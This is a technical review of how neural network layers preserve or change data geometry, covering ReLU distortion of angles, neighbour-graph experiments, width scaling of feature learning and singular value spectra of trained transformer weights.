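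Changing the features can speed up learning considerably. Bordelon and Pehlevan also considered data whose variance falls as a power law from one direction to the next, so that a lazy network's loss after t training steps falls like t^(−b), with a smaller b for harder tasks. If b is below 1, the loss of an infinitely wide network that learns features falls faster, like t^(−2b/(1+b)), at any depth. For b = 0.5, reducing the loss by a factor of 100 takes a lazy network 10,000 times as many steps, but a network that learns features only 1,000 times as many. If b is 1 or more, both networks improve at the same rate.

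## What a ReLU adds to a near isometry

The contrast Hehl and colleagues draw between linear and ReLU layers is weaker than they state, because training can make linear layers change geometry. For their other claim, that a ReLU makes such changes possible, they give experiments and Theorem 3.3, which is about a ReLU applied after an exact isometry.

### An isometry chosen for three points

Let x, y and z be points in n dimensions. Suppose that y is at least as far from x as z is, and that z isn't a combination of x and y. Theorem 3.3 states that for any width m ≥ n there is an m × n isometry A and a bias vector b such that

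‖ReLU(Ax + b) − ReLU(Ay + b)‖ < ‖ReLU(Ax + b) − ReLU(Az + b)‖.

So y starts out no closer to x than z is, but ends up closer than z. The bias didn't matter for linear layers, but it matters here because it affects which numbers are negative.

The proof rotates the points until x and y have no positive coordinates and z has at least one, using the bias to cancel a positive coordinate of y if necessary. The ReLU then sends x and y to the origin, but not z.

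Take x = (1, 0, 0), y = (0, 2, 0) and z = (1, 0, 1), so that x is 2.24 from y and 1 from z. Let b be zero and let A flip the signs of the first two coordinates. A is an isometry, so the points move to (−1, 0, 0), (0, −2, 0) and (−1, 0, 1) with their distances unchanged. The ReLU then maps them to (0, 0, 0), (0, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1). The distance from x to y is now 0, while the distance from x to z is still 1.

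This proves only that such a layer exists. Each of the eight ways to choose the signs of the three coordinates is an isometry, but only this one reverses the order. If A flips no signs, the ReLU changes nothing, because none of the coordinates is negative. For any finite data set and any isometry, a large enough bias makes every coordinate positive, so the ReLU layer is an exact isometry on the data. We can't tell from the theorem which kind of layer to expect from random weights or from training.

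Hehl and colleagues' informal version, which covers "any three vertices", is also too strong. If z lies on the line segment between x and y, no ReLU layer can reverse the order. Each unit's output is monotonic along a straight line, so every coordinate of z's features lies between those of x and y. But the construction works whenever z is off the line through x and y. We can rotate y − x onto the first axis, use the bias to make the first coordinate of both points negative, and keep the other coordinates positive.

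### How a random ReLU layer changes angles

To calculate the effect on angles for a typical layer, let the features be √(2/m)·ReLU(Wx), where W has independent standard normal entries and there is no bias. The extra factor of √2 compensates for the ReLU, which halves the squared length on average.

Take two unit vectors x and y at an angle θ. The inner product of their features is the average of 2·ReLU(w·x)·ReLU(w·y) over the m units, where w is a unit's row of weights. In a very wide layer, this is close to its expected value. Only the part of w in the plane of x and y matters. Its squared length is 2 on average, and it points in a random direction, at an angle φ from x. Both w·x and w·y are positive when φ lies between θ − π/2 and π/2, so the expected value is

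(2/π) ∫ cos φ · cos(φ − θ) dφ = (sin θ + (π − θ)cos θ)/π,

where the integral runs over that range. For θ = 0 this equals 1, so the layer preserves lengths, and the new angle θ′ satisfies

cos θ′ = (sin θ + (π − θ)cos θ)/π.

*Depth Degeneracy in Neural Networks* (Jakub and Nica, 2023) credits the underlying formula to Cho and Saul (2009). For perpendicular inputs, the right-hand side is 1/π, or 0.318, which gives an angle of about 71°. For inputs at 60° it is 0.609, which gives about 52°.

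| Angle before | Angle after | Distance between unit vectors before | Distance after | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10° | 9.8° | 0.174 | 0.171 | 0.98 |
| 30° | 28.3° | 0.518 | 0.488 | 0.94 |
| 60° | 52.5° | 1.000 | 0.884 | 0.88 |
| 90° | 71.4° | 1.414 | 1.168 | 0.83 |
| 180° | 90° | 2.000 | 1.414 | 0.71 |

Unlike a wide random linear layer, this is not a near isometry, even up to scale, because large distances shrink more than small ones.

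In the limit of infinite width, the layer still preserves the order of all distances between inputs of the same length. The derivative of cos θ′ with respect to θ is −(π − θ)sin θ/π, which is negative between 0° and 180°, so θ′ always rises with θ. When all inputs have the same length, a larger angle means a larger distance, both before and after the layer. The k-nearest-neighbour graph is therefore also preserved for every k. The outputs again have equal lengths, so the same is true after any fixed number of layers. By Hehl and colleagues' measure, such a network leaves the geometry unchanged, although it has a ReLU in every layer.

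Short distances barely shrink, so the length of a curve, which is a sum of many short distances, shrinks much less than the distance between its ends. One layer reduces the distance between the ends of a quarter circle of unit vectors from 1.41 to 1.17, but in the infinite-width limit the curve between them is still 1.57 long, so the layer in effect bends the curve. At finite width, Hanin, Jeong and Rolnick (2021), in *Deep ReLU Networks Preserve Expected Length*, proved that the expected length shrinks slightly with depth. Many researchers had believed that it grew exponentially.

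### Unequal lengths

Real inputs usually differ in length. *Better NTK Conditioning* (2023) gives the inner product of the features for any two inputs as ‖x‖‖y‖cos θ′, so the angle map still applies. But the layer only shrinks distances between inputs that point in different directions. Distances along a single direction stay the same, because doubling an input doubles its features.

This can reverse the order of two distances. Let x and y be unit vectors at 60°, and let z = 1.95x. At the input, x is 0.95 from z and 1.00 from y. After a very wide random layer, x is still 0.95 from z but only 0.88 from y, so y is now closer to x than z is. The layer in Theorem 3.3 was chosen to fit the points, but here almost any draw of the weights would reverse the order.

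Such reversals are limited. Let u = w·x and v = w·y, and pair the unit that has weights w with one that has weights −w. The squared differences between each unit's outputs for x and y add up to (u − v)² if u and v have the same sign, and to u² + v², which is at least half of (u − v)², if they have opposite signs. Since w and −w are equally likely, the layer reduces the expected squared distance by at most half. In the infinite-width limit, no distance therefore shrinks by more than a factor of √2, and the neighbour graph stays the same if each point's (k + 1)-th neighbour is more than 1.42 times as far away as its k-th.

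### Finite width and depth

The new angle is random at finite width. For small angles, Jakub and Nica find that the logarithm of sin²θ′ has a variance of about 8/m, so the angle varies by about 4.5% in a layer of 1,000 units. The ReLU sets about half of the units to zero, which makes this variance twice that of a linear layer of the same width. One wide layer can therefore reverse the order of two distances only if they are already close.

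Depth makes this worse, because it brings all the angles closer together. In the infinite-width limit, angles of 90° and 60° both fall to slightly below 5° after 100 layers. The angle that started at 90° is still larger, but only by about 2%. In a network with 1,000 units per layer, each angle also accumulates random variation of roughly 25%, so a 2% difference can't reliably survive.

Jakub and Nica also show that finite width makes angles shrink faster. With infinite width, the angle after ℓ layers is roughly 3π/ℓ radians. With finite width m, each layer shrinks the angle by about an extra fraction 1/m, which becomes the larger effect once the network is deeper than it is wide. They checked their approximation on 5,000 random networks of width 256, starting from an angle of 0.1 radians. A statistical test couldn't distinguish the predicted distribution of angles from the simulated one after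 1 layer or after 30.

The collapse of angles seems to matter in practice. When Jakub and Nica trained 45 architectures on three image datasets, the architectures with smaller predicted angles at initialisation tended to be less accurate on test data.

### Random biases

Biases can remove most of the distortion. Suppose that each unit's bias is a uniform draw between −λ and λ, where λ is large compared with typical values of w·x. Most units are then on for both inputs or off for both, and only a few are on for one input and off for the other. Averaging over the weights and biases, the expected squared distance between the features of two inputs at distance D is close to

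D² − 0.27·D³/λ.

With λ = 5, a distance of 1 shrinks by less than 3%. The formula depends only on D, so for data in a ball of radius 1, the layer preserves the order of distances even when the inputs have different lengths. In the example above, z would stay closer to x than y.

*The Separation Capacity of Random Neural Networks* (2021) proves that wide random ReLU layers with such biases preserve distances between nearby points with high probability, for both finite and infinite data sets. It also shows that two of these layers in succession can make two classes linearly separable, so that a single flat boundary divides them, if the classes don't touch and the layers are wide enough. In the proof, the first layer separates a finite set of centre points, and because it keeps nearby points close together, the result extends to the rest of each class. The first layer's width needs to grow only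 with the logarithm of the number of centres, but the second layer may have to be exponentially wide for complicated data.

### A disputed theorem about random ReLU networks

An earlier paper, *On the Stability of Deep Networks* (Giryes, Sapiro and Bronstein, 2014), reached a different conclusion about angles. It proved that random layers preserve distances, but it measured distance in the usual way only at the input. Its output distance is roughly the number of units that are on for one input and off for the other. A random unit differs in this way with probability θ/π, where θ is the angle between the inputs, so the count gives an estimate of the angle.

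In a longer paper, which appeared in a journal in 2016, they added a theorem about ordinary distances at the output. It is about layers without the factor √2, applied to a data set inside the unit ball, and requires a width that depends on the complexity of the data. According to the theorem, the squared distance after the ReLU is close to

½‖x − y‖² + ‖x‖‖y‖ψ, where ψ = (sin θ − θ cos θ)/π.

Since ψ increases with θ, this formula implies that distances shrink most between points separated by small angles. Points of the same class are often separated by smaller angles than points of different classes, so the theorem suggested that even untrained networks shrink distances within classes more than distances between classes.

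A comment from 2019 accepted that the random layers preserve distances with high probability, but objected that the relation to angles is the opposite one, with smaller angles giving weaker shrinkage. The objection is correct. When we expand the squared distance, the inner product of the features has a minus sign, and the result is

½‖x − y‖² − ‖x‖‖y‖ψ.

For perpendicular unit vectors, the published formula gives a squared distance of 1.32 and the corrected one gives 0.68. After the ReLU, each vector has squared length ½ and no negative coordinates, so the squared distance cannot exceed ½ + ½ = 1, which rules out the published value.

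The correction reverses the conclusion about classes. Suppose unit vectors are 10° apart within a class and 90° apart between classes, so the distance between classes is 8.1 times the distance within them. The published formula predicts that one layer raises this ratio to 9.1, but the layer lowers it to 6.8.

In *Correction*, Giryes, Sapiro and Bronstein (2020) agreed that one of the formulas was wrong but argued that the error affected only one claim in the original paper. Their theorem about angles still holds, because it gives the new cosine as cos θ + ψ, which is the angle map derived above. The paper also had a corollary that squared distances after the ReLU lie between half and all of their original values. With the corrected sign, they lie between a quarter and a half, so the corollary holds only if we add the factor √2. The tutorial by Ghojogh and colleagues, published the year after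 the reply, still states the original theorem and corollary and refers readers to the 2016 proofs.

The comment then concluded that networks with random Gaussian weights can't treat pairs of points from the same class differently from pairs from different classes, and so can't help to explain why deep networks classify well. This is reasonable if the aim is to bring the points of each class closer together, since random weights don't depend on the labels. But *The Separation Capacity of Random Neural Networks* shows that random layers can still help with classification by making classes linearly separable without bringing the points of each class closer together.

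### How far the contrast holds

A simple example shows what a ReLU adds. On a line, the points −1 and 1 belong to one class and the point 0 belongs to another. Linear layers keep the middle point between the other two, so no linear network can make these classes linearly separable, however it is trained.

The map x ↦ (x, −x)/√2 is an isometry from the line into the plane. With a ReLU after it, the map sends the points −1, 0 and 1 to (0, 0.71), (0, 0) and (0.71, 0). The sum of the two coordinates is now 0.71 for the outer points and 0 for the middle one, so a threshold on the sum separates the classes. The order of the distances hasn't changed, however, and the nearest-neighbour graph still joins each outer point to the middle one. The ReLU's main effect here is to bend the line, and the graph that Hehl and colleagues use to show the importance of the ReLU doesn't show this effect.

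The contrast between linear and ReLU layers therefore holds for which functions a network can compute but not for neighbour graphs, even in the lazy regime of their Theorem 3.2, which assumes training inputs of length 1 and no biases. For a finite set of points of length 1 with no tied distances, a wide enough random layer keeps the neighbour graph both before and after the ReLU, and lazy training moves the features too little to change it. If a trained ReLU network changes the neighbour graph of such points, the cause must be something this theorem leaves out, such as a narrower layer, more depth, biases or training that isn't lazy.

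## Experiments on small networks

The networks that Hehl and colleagues trained differ from those in their theorem in all four of these ways. They are at most 50 units wide and up to 15 layers deep, they have biases, and nothing in their training constrains the weights to stay near their starting values. Only the paper's simulations of random linear networks come close to the setting of one of its theorems.

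### Random linear networks

Hehl and colleagues drew 50 points from the unit ball in three dimensions and built two graphs. One joins each point to its five nearest neighbours, and the other joins every pair of points closer than 0.3. At each width they drew 1,000 random linear networks and counted how many left each graph unchanged. The proportion approached one as the width grew, and it did so at smaller widths for the second graph. In both cases the networks needed less width than the theorems' guarantees require.

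A single changed edge counts as a failure in this test, so the result depends on the pair of points whose distance is closest to 0.3. In a typical set of 50 points, we estimate that this distance differs from 0.3 by about 0.65%. For a single layer, the theorem for fixed-radius graphs then guarantees success with 95% probability at about 260,000 units. But a random layer with m units typically changes a distance by a fraction 1/√(2m), so about 32,000 units should be enough to keep that pair's distance on the same side of 0.3.

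The smallest gap in the nearest-neighbour graph is about 0.13%, which is why the guaranteed width was 24 million. By the same kind of estimate, about one million units should be enough. These numbers vary a lot between sets of points because the required width is inversely proportional to the square of the smallest gap. If the gap is three times larger, the layer needs a ninth of the width.

The union bound is also especially loose for three-dimensional data. The changes in all 1,225 distances depend only on AᵀA, a symmetric 3 by 3 matrix with six independent entries. About 1,900 units are enough to keep every squared distance in the whole three-dimensional space within 10%, with 95% probability. The union bound requires 4,800 units to do this for the 50 points alone.

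The simulations confirm the theorem in its easiest case, where a moderately wide layer is a near isometry on the whole input space. They don't cover high-dimensional data.

### Trained linear networks

Hu and colleagues trained linear networks with widths from 10 to 1,000 and depths from 1 to 700. Their data were 16 random inputs of 1,024 numbers each, and a random linear map gave each input a target of ten numbers. They trained every network from both Gaussian and orthogonal initial weights, and drew heat maps of the loss relative to its starting value after 1,258 and 10,000 steps.

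The maps show a sharp boundary between networks that learned and networks that didn't. The boundary follows a fixed ratio of width to depth with Gaussian weights, but lies at about the same width for every depth with orthogonal weights. The theory of convergence predicts both patterns, but the experiment measured only the loss, so any change in the geometry has to be calculated.

None of these networks is wide enough to meet the conditions of the theorem on orthogonal weights, which requires at least as many hidden units as inputs (1,024 here). Its other condition requires about 18,000 hidden units for these data, even if the unspecified constant is only 1. Training therefore succeeded at widths far below those for which the proof shows that every hidden layer stays close to an isometry.

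We can still estimate how much the geometry changed, if we assume that training was close to lazy and that the last layer did little of the work. The outputs depend on the features only through the ten hidden directions that the last layer keeps. At the start, a fraction of about 10/m of a feature vector's squared length lies in these directions. To produce the targets, the network has to raise this to about 100/m of the original squared length. The network is linear, so the same holds for differences between inputs, and training multiplies a typical distance at the last hidden layer by about

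√(1 + 90/m).

This is an increase of 4% at width 1,000. At width 100 it is 38%, too large for the lazy approximation to be reliable. A network can thus reach a low loss with its geometry almost intact or substantially changed, and the heat maps look the same in both cases.

The deeper Gaussian networks had already lost the geometry before training. A product of L random layers of width m effectively acts on only about m/(L + 1) directions, and the 16 inputs span 16 dimensions. At width 1,000, the data therefore lose much of their shape beyond about 60 layers. At 700 layers, fewer than two effective directions remain.

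### Neighbour graphs in trained ReLU networks

Hehl and colleagues' main experiments cover more than 20,000 ReLU networks, with widths of 15, 25 and 50 and depths of 7, 10 and 15. Each network was trained to distinguish two classes, using either real data from similar categories, such as handwritten ones and sevens, sneakers and sandals, or cars and planes, or one of four synthetic data sets. All networks reached more than 99% accuracy on their training data, and most results are averages over 50 networks trained from different random initial weights.

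The paper compares what these networks do to their data with Ricci flow, a process in geometry that shrinks positively curved regions and expands negatively curved ones. To apply this to a neighbour graph, we need a notion of curvature for an edge. Hehl and colleagues mainly use Ollivier's. For two joined points u and v, it is

1 − W₁(u, v)/d(u, v),

where d counts the steps between two points along the graph, and W₁ is the average number of steps needed to move the neighbours of u onto the neighbours of v by the cheapest matching. Inside a tight cluster the two points share most of their neighbours, so little movement is necessary and the curvature is positive. An edge that bridges two clusters usually has negative curvature.

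The curvature at a point is the average curvature of its edges. For each point and layer, Hehl and colleagues also compute how much further away the point's current neighbours are, on average, in the next layer's graph. They correlate the two quantities across layers and call the result the local Ricci evolution coefficient. A negative value means that the point's neighbours tend to move away more at layers where its curvature is low.

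On the real data, the average coefficient ranged from −0.27 for shirts and dresses in the smallest networks to −0.76 for cars and planes in the largest. In the latter case, 98% of the points had a negative coefficient. For the synthetic data, the table compares the average coefficients of untrained networks with those of trained ten-layer networks.

| Synthetic data set | Untrained | Trained, width 15 | Trained, width 25 | Trained, width 50 |
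|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | −0.04 | −0.43 | −0.43 | −0.47 |
| II | 0.04 | −0.29 | −0.37 | −0.41 |
| III | −0.02 | −0.59 | −0.63 | −0.66 |
| IV | −0.04 | −0.45 | −0.40 | −0.34 |

Training clearly produces the pattern, since the coefficients of untrained networks are close to zero. The effect of width is less clear. Hehl and colleagues write that larger networks systematically have more points with negative coefficients, but on the fourth data set, the share of these points in seven-layer networks fell from 83% at width 15 to 75% at width 50.

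The coefficient is also a poor test of whether geometry survives, for two reasons. First, it is a correlation, so it gives the direction of a relationship but not the amount of change. A network that moves a few edges can score as high as one that rearranges the whole graph, and if no edge ever changes, the coefficient is undefined. Second, joined points are already one step apart, the minimum, so their distance in steps can only stay the same or grow. The coefficient can therefore detect differences in how far neighbours scatter, but it cannot detect a neighbourhood contracting.

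The results on community structure are easier to interpret. Hehl and colleagues treat the two classes as communities and compute the graph's modularity, which is the share of edges that join points in the same class, minus the share expected if edges were random but each point kept its number of neighbours. Values above 0.3 usually indicate strong communities. In all data sets, modularity rose from layer to layer, while a measure of the edges between the classes fell. The change was smaller for real images, especially handwritten digits, because the raw images are already fairly well separated by class.

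A third measure, the difference in average curvature between edges within a class and edges across classes, was sensitive to a few misclassified images. For ones and sevens, it collapsed in the later layers, but it rose steadily when Hehl and colleagues removed the five misclassified images from the 1,000 in the test set. Most of the edges across classes had joined a misclassified image to correctly classified images that the network had placed around it, so they resembled edges within a class.

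Hehl and colleagues also tracked the coefficient during training. It fell sharply at first, then levelled off or rose once test accuracy had stabilised. They originally proposed this as a signal for when to stop training, and a similar turning point across layers as a guide to choosing the network's depth. In the abstract of the conference version, they say only that their results suggest connections with training time and depth.

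### Why these results can't isolate the ReLU

In the experiments, trained ReLU networks rearrange neighbour graphs according to class. Hehl and colleagues take this as evidence that the ReLU is essential, but the networks are far too narrow for their theorems about linear layers to apply. At 50 units, a single random linear layer typically changes a squared distance by 20%. After 15 such layers, two perpendicular difference vectors that started at the same length typically differ in length by a factor of about 1.7. A linear network of this size would therefore rearrange the neighbour graph before any training.

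The training also differs from what the theorem assumes. Hehl and colleagues used cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, instead of squared error, and PyTorch's default starting weights, which are too small to preserve lengths. A square layer with these weights divides the squared length of a vector by about three, even without a ReLU. Small starting weights also make training less lazy, as the exact results on linear networks showed.

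We would need to train linear networks of the same size on the same data to find out what the ReLU contributes, but the September 2025 version of the paper reports none. A linear network might not reach 99% accuracy on the more entangled synthetic data sets, which would make the comparison difficult. It probably could on ones and sevens, because a flat boundary separates these digits almost perfectly.

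Anthony Baptista and colleagues had earlier proposed a global version of the coefficient, which uses the total curvature of the graph and the sum of all distances. Hehl and colleagues computed it for untrained networks and found averages between −0.20 and −0.39, with negative values for at least 89% of the networks on every data set. A negative global coefficient is therefore not evidence that a network has learned anything about geometry. A similar control that removes the ReLU instead of the training would test Hehl and colleagues' main conclusion.

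### How far features move as width grows

Width matters here mainly because features move less as width grows under some scalings, such as the neural tangent parametrisation. Most practical networks use neither that scaling nor the maximal update parametrisation. They start with hidden weights of variance proportional to 1/m and use one learning rate for all layers, chosen by trial and error.

Haas, Bordt and colleagues (2025), in *On the Surprising Effectiveness of Large Learning Rates under Standard Width Scaling*, studied this standard scaling. Earlier theory had predicted that it must either become unstable or stop learning features as width grows. We can see why by counting powers of m in one step of gradient descent with learning rate proportional to m^(−α):

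- The update to the last layer is the error times the features. Its effect on the output involves the squared length of the features, which is proportional to m, so the output changes by an amount of order m^(1−α).
- A hidden layer receives the error through the last layer's weights, which are of order 1/√m. Each unit's value therefore changes by only m^(1/2−α).
- The first layer receives the same signal, but the squared length of its input doesn't grow with m. Its units change by m^(−1/2−α).

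With α = 1, the output changes by a constant amount and the hidden features by 1/√m, so wide networks are lazy. With α = 1/2, the hidden features change by a constant amount, but the output grows like √m.

Whether this growth is harmful depends on the loss. For squared error, the error signal is the output minus the target, so a huge output causes a huge update, which makes the next output larger still. For cross-entropy, the signal is the difference between the predicted probabilities and the correct label, so each of its entries stays between −1 and 1 however large the output is. Haas and colleagues prove that training with cross-entropy remains stable for α between 1/2 and 1, and that at α = 1/2 every hidden layer except the first learns features at a rate that doesn't depend on width.

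They then measured how the accumulated weight changes affected the units' values in networks trained on CIFAR-10, with a learning rate proportional to 1/√m. The effect was about the same at every width in the hidden layers, but shrank in the first layer as the network widened. The predicted rates were already accurate at a width of about 500. In further experiments with widths up to 16,384, the largest stable learning rate for deep networks fell roughly like 1/√m with cross-entropy and like 1/m with the squared error. The best learning rate was often close to the largest stable one. Tuning the learning rate at each width is therefore likely to let features move under cross-entropy but keep them nearly fixed under the squared error.

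Haas and colleagues also tested whether weight changes in wide networks gradually stop lining up with the features they act on, which would reduce the effect of a given change on the data. They trained language models of several widths and compared the length of ΔW·h, where ΔW is the weight change and h the incoming features, with the greatest length that the spectral norm of ΔW allows. The ratio declined somewhat during training but hardly depended on width, even after about 2,000 batches. The weight changes therefore continued to act on the directions that the data occupy.

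The counting above doesn't involve the activation function, so it should also hold for linear networks. Haas and colleagues simulated two-layer linear networks with squared error and found that the largest stable learning rate falls like 1/m. The theorems on fixed geometry assume squared error and small steps. Under standard scaling, such steps leave the features of a wide network almost unchanged.

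Hehl and colleagues trained their networks with cross-entropy and the optimiser Adam, which rescales each weight's gradient so that the weight moves by roughly the learning rate at every step. According to Haas and colleagues, the hidden features in this setup change equally at every width if the learning rate is inversely proportional to the width m. Hehl and colleagues kept the rate at 0.001 for all widths, so going from 15 to 50 units should have made the features move more per step.

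These measurements still don't show what happens to distances. If every data point's features shift by the same vector, each unit's value changes but the geometry doesn't.

### Stretching some regions more than others

A nonlinear network can also stretch different parts of the input space by different amounts, which a linear network cannot do. Zavatone-Veth, Yang and colleagues (2023) measured this directly in *Neural networks learn to magnify areas near decision boundaries*. Let J be the matrix of derivatives of the features with respect to the input, evaluated at an input x. A small step v from x moves the features by about Jv, which has squared length vᵀJᵀJv. The matrix JᵀJ is the metric that the network induces at x. The square root of its determinant, which equals the product of the singular values of J, is the factor by which the network magnifies small volumes there.

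For a linear network, J is the same matrix everywhere, so Zavatone-Veth and colleagues set deep linear networks aside, noting that they "trivially yield flat, constant metrics". But a metric that is constant across the input space can still change during training. For example, a linear layer can learn to double lengths along one direction, and it then does so at every input. The volume factor can stay at 1 even when the metric changes, as it does if the layer doubles lengths along one direction and halves them along another.

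In wide random networks with smooth activations, the magnification depends only on the length of the input, so it is unrelated to the classes. Zavatone-Veth and colleagues trained networks with 5, 20 and 250 hidden units to separate points on the two sides of a wave-shaped curve in the plane. After training, the magnification was greatest near the peaks of the curve at all three widths, and at 250 units it followed the boundary closely.

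They found the same pattern in larger networks. For a single-layer network trained on handwritten digits, they computed the magnification along the straight line between an image of a seven and an image of a six. After training, it peaked near the middle, where the network's answer changes. In a 34-layer residual network with 92% test accuracy on CIFAR-10, the contrast in magnification between boundary regions and the rest grew with depth. Replacing the smooth activations with ReLUs gave similar results, although the magnification in ReLU networks is constant within each region where the same units are active.

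The evidence for the larger networks comes from lines and planes through a few images, and most of the blended images along them look nothing like real ones. The results are also mostly visual and don't include a systematic comparison of lazy and feature-learning networks, though in the lazy limit the magnification would keep its initial symmetry. The published version, *How does training shape the Riemannian geometry of neural network representations?* (2026), reports the same main findings.

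This is better evidence that nonlinearity matters than a rewired neighbour graph is, because linear networks can also rewire the graph but can't stretch the space near a boundary more than elsewhere.

### A more direct test

We could test the claim about linear networks by training them on handwritten ones and sevens, at widths from 100 to 10,000, and measuring the geometry of every layer. To cover both regimes, we could train one set of networks with the neural tangent parametrisation and another with the maximal update parametrisation. All networks should reach the same training loss, because the weights of a network that has learned less will usually have moved less. Training a matching set with ReLUs would show how the nonlinearity changes the results.

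The table gives rough calculated estimates for a two-layer linear network with fixed output weights and two inputs at distance 1 whose targets are +1 and −1. It shows the typical random error in the distance between the inputs before training, and the average amount by which training then increases that distance.

| Width | Random error before training | Increase from lazy training | Increase with feature learning |
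|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 7% | 1.5% | 124% |
| 1,000 | 2.2% | 0.15% | 124% |
| 10,000 | 0.7% | 0.015% | 124% |

In the lazy networks, the random error from initialisation is much larger than the effect of training. Each trained network should therefore be compared with its own starting point as well as with the raw data, or this error will hide what training did.

The share of neighbour-graph edges that are preserved is more informative than whether the whole graph is identical, since a single near-tie can determine whether it is. The singular values need to be measured separately over all input directions and over the span of the data, since the two results can differ greatly even in a random layer.

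Varying the relative size of the layers' starting weights would also be useful. Chou, Le and colleagues argue in *Feature Learning beyond the Lazy-Rich Dichotomy* that the usual division into lazy and rich regimes hides several kinds of feature learning. One example is the semi-structured lazy regime of Dominé and colleagues. An experiment that used only the tangent kernel to identify lazy networks would misclassify networks in this regime.

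## Weight matrices in large trained networks, and networks held near isometry

Developers rarely publish the starting weights of large models, so researchers compare a trained matrix with a random one of the same shape instead. The singular values of a large matrix with independent entries of equal variance follow the Marchenko-Pastur law. For a square matrix, this is the quarter-ellipse from 0 to 2 described earlier, and for other shapes the singular values lie between the limits in Gordon's theorem. The part of a trained spectrum that still fits the law is called the bulk, and singular values beyond its edges are called outliers.

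A matrix whose spectrum fits the law perfectly is still not an isometry, and square matrices are the furthest from being one. Even a random layer with four times as many outputs as inputs, a common shape in language models, scales vectors by factors from 0.5 to 1.5, depending on their direction.

### How many singular values leave the bulk

Nishikawa, Shimizu and Hashiguchi (2025), in *Evaluating Singular Value Thresholds for DNN Weight Matrices*, counted outlying singular values in three small vision networks. A layer of AlexNet with 4,096 singular values had 11 outliers after training on MNIST and 10 after training on CIFAR-10. In certain linear networks, the number of outliers is at most twice the number of outputs. Both tasks have ten classes, so this AlexNet layer is within that limit of 20, although AlexNet has ReLUs and is not linear. Other layers exceeded the limit. The first layer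 of a simpler network had 51 outliers out of 1,024 on MNIST and 226 on CIFAR-10.

Nishikawa and colleagues chose these networks because their spectra don't have heavy tails, in which the number of singular values falls off slowly as their size increases, like a power law. According to *Diffract* (2026), outliers typically emerge during training, and well-trained models later develop heavy tails.

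Weight matrices within one model can differ a lot in how well they fit the Marchenko-Pastur law. *Pruning Deep Neural Networks via the Marchenko-Pastur Distribution* (Berlyand, Bourdais and colleagues, 2026) shows two matrices from the same trained vision model, ViT-B/16. One has 99.73% of its spectrum in the bulk, which leaves about two outliers among 768 singular values. The other has 73% in the bulk and fits the law poorly.

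ViT-B/16 is a transformer, the architecture behind most large language models. A transformer represents its input as a sequence of tokens, such as words or image patches, and each of its blocks has two parts. The attention part mixes information between tokens. Its query and key matrices determine how much information each token receives from the others, its value matrix determines what that information is, and its output matrix maps the result back. The feed-forward part then acts on each token separately, with an up-projection to a larger width and a down-projection back.

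Staats, Thamm and Rosenow (2024), in *Small Singular Values Matter*, compared these matrices in BERT, Pythia-410M and Llama-3.1-8B. In all three language models, the query matrices had larger outliers than the attention-output matrices, which stayed close to the random law. Conjecture's *basic facts about language models during training* reports that the attention-output matrix is also an exception in its individual weights, whose histogram stays mostly Gaussian throughout training.

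*Spectral Outliers Reveal Dominant Learned Structure in Transformer Attention* (Dewage, Pensky and colleagues, 2026) reports far more outliers across 11 transformers, but its cut-off is too low. It estimates the edge of the bulk from the median singular value with a formula that underestimates the random part. When this estimate is put into the standard expression for the edge, a purely random square matrix gets a cut-off of about 1.14 instead of 2, and 31% of its singular values lie above it. The table compares the paper's average counts per layer with the number this cut-off would flag in a random matrix of the same shape.

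| Matrix | Singular values | Reported outliers | Expected in a random matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B, query | 4,096 | 1,519 | about 1,290 |
| LLaMA-2-7B, value | 4,096 | 1,392 | about 1,290 |
| LLaMA-3-8B, query | 4,096 | 1,535 | about 1,290 |
| LLaMA-3-8B, key | 1,024 | 341 | about 140 |
| LLaMA-3-8B, value | 1,024 | 219 | about 140 |

These matrices each have only around 80 to 250 more large singular values than random ones. Dewage and colleagues also emphasise that the value matrices have fewer outliers in LLaMA-3-8B than in LLaMA-2-7B. Most of that difference comes from the shape of the matrices. In LLaMA-3-8B, several query heads share one set of keys and values, so its value matrices have only a quarter as many singular values.

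### Learned directions inside a random bulk

Training can change the geometry even if the spectrum stays mostly random. Nishikawa and colleagues model a trained matrix as a random matrix plus a learned low-rank part. In the simplest case, the sum is A + θuvᵀ, where A is a square Gaussian matrix of the usual scale and u and v are unit vectors that don't depend on A. A theorem by Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi, which they use, shows that in the limit of large width the spectrum of this sum has one outlier, at θ + 1/θ, if θ is above 1, and no outlier if θ is 1 or less.

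The new matrix sends v to Av + θu. In a wide layer Av has length close to 1 and is nearly perpendicular to u, so the layer now stretches v by

√(1 + θ²).

For θ = 0.9, the layer stretches v by a factor of 1.35. Training can therefore lengthen a direction by up to 41% without producing an outlier. For θ = 3, the layer stretches v by a factor of 3.16, and the only visible sign among thousands of singular values is an outlier at 3.33.

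The effect on the data depends on whether the data vary along v. Staats and colleagues tested this by comparing the principal directions of the features that enter a layer with the layer's singular directions. They scored each singular direction by its largest inner product with any principal direction. In one of BERT's up-projections, the outliers scored above 0.5, and directions in the bulk scored much lower. Random directions in 768 dimensions would score about 0.12.

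A random layer preserves the lengths only of vectors that don't line up with a few of its singular directions, but after training, the directions with the most extreme stretch factors line up with directions in the data. The score ignores how much the data vary along the matching direction, so it doesn't measure how much typical distances changed.

In Pythia, the large singular values were already aligned with the data after 1,000 training steps. In the block that Staats and colleagues tracked, the attention-output matrix later lost this alignment, so a matrix that looks random at the end of training may have looked less random earlier.

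### The smallest singular values

The random law puts many singular values of a square matrix near zero, so small ones are not evidence of learning. Rectangular matrices are more informative because their random law has a lower edge above zero. *SETOL* (2025) notes that well-trained rectangular layers generally keep all their singular values above zero. But Staats and colleagues found singular values below the random law's lower edge in the up-projections of all three language models. The corresponding directions again overlapped with those of the data, so these layers have learned to shrink some of the directions that the data use.

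To test whether small singular values matter, Staats and colleagues set a tenth of the singular values to zero in all matrices of one type at a time. In Pythia's up- and down-projections, removing the smallest tenth did more damage than removing a tenth from the middle. In BERT, removing the smallest tenth before fine-tuning it to answer yes-or-no questions hardly affected final accuracy, but removing it afterwards caused a sharp drop. The published version of *Small Singular Values Matter* states that after fine-tuning, the smallest tenth can be the third most influential part of the spectrum.

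Tests of this kind show that a network uses a direction, but the network may not have learned it. Staats and colleagues demonstrated this by training two small image classifiers, one of them with its first two layers frozen at their random starting weights. They then removed up to 80% of the singular values in those two layers, starting with the smallest. Accuracy fell from 53.5% to 50% in the fully trained network, but from 46% to random guessing in the one with frozen layers. Its later layers had come to depend on fine details of a random map that the removal destroyed.

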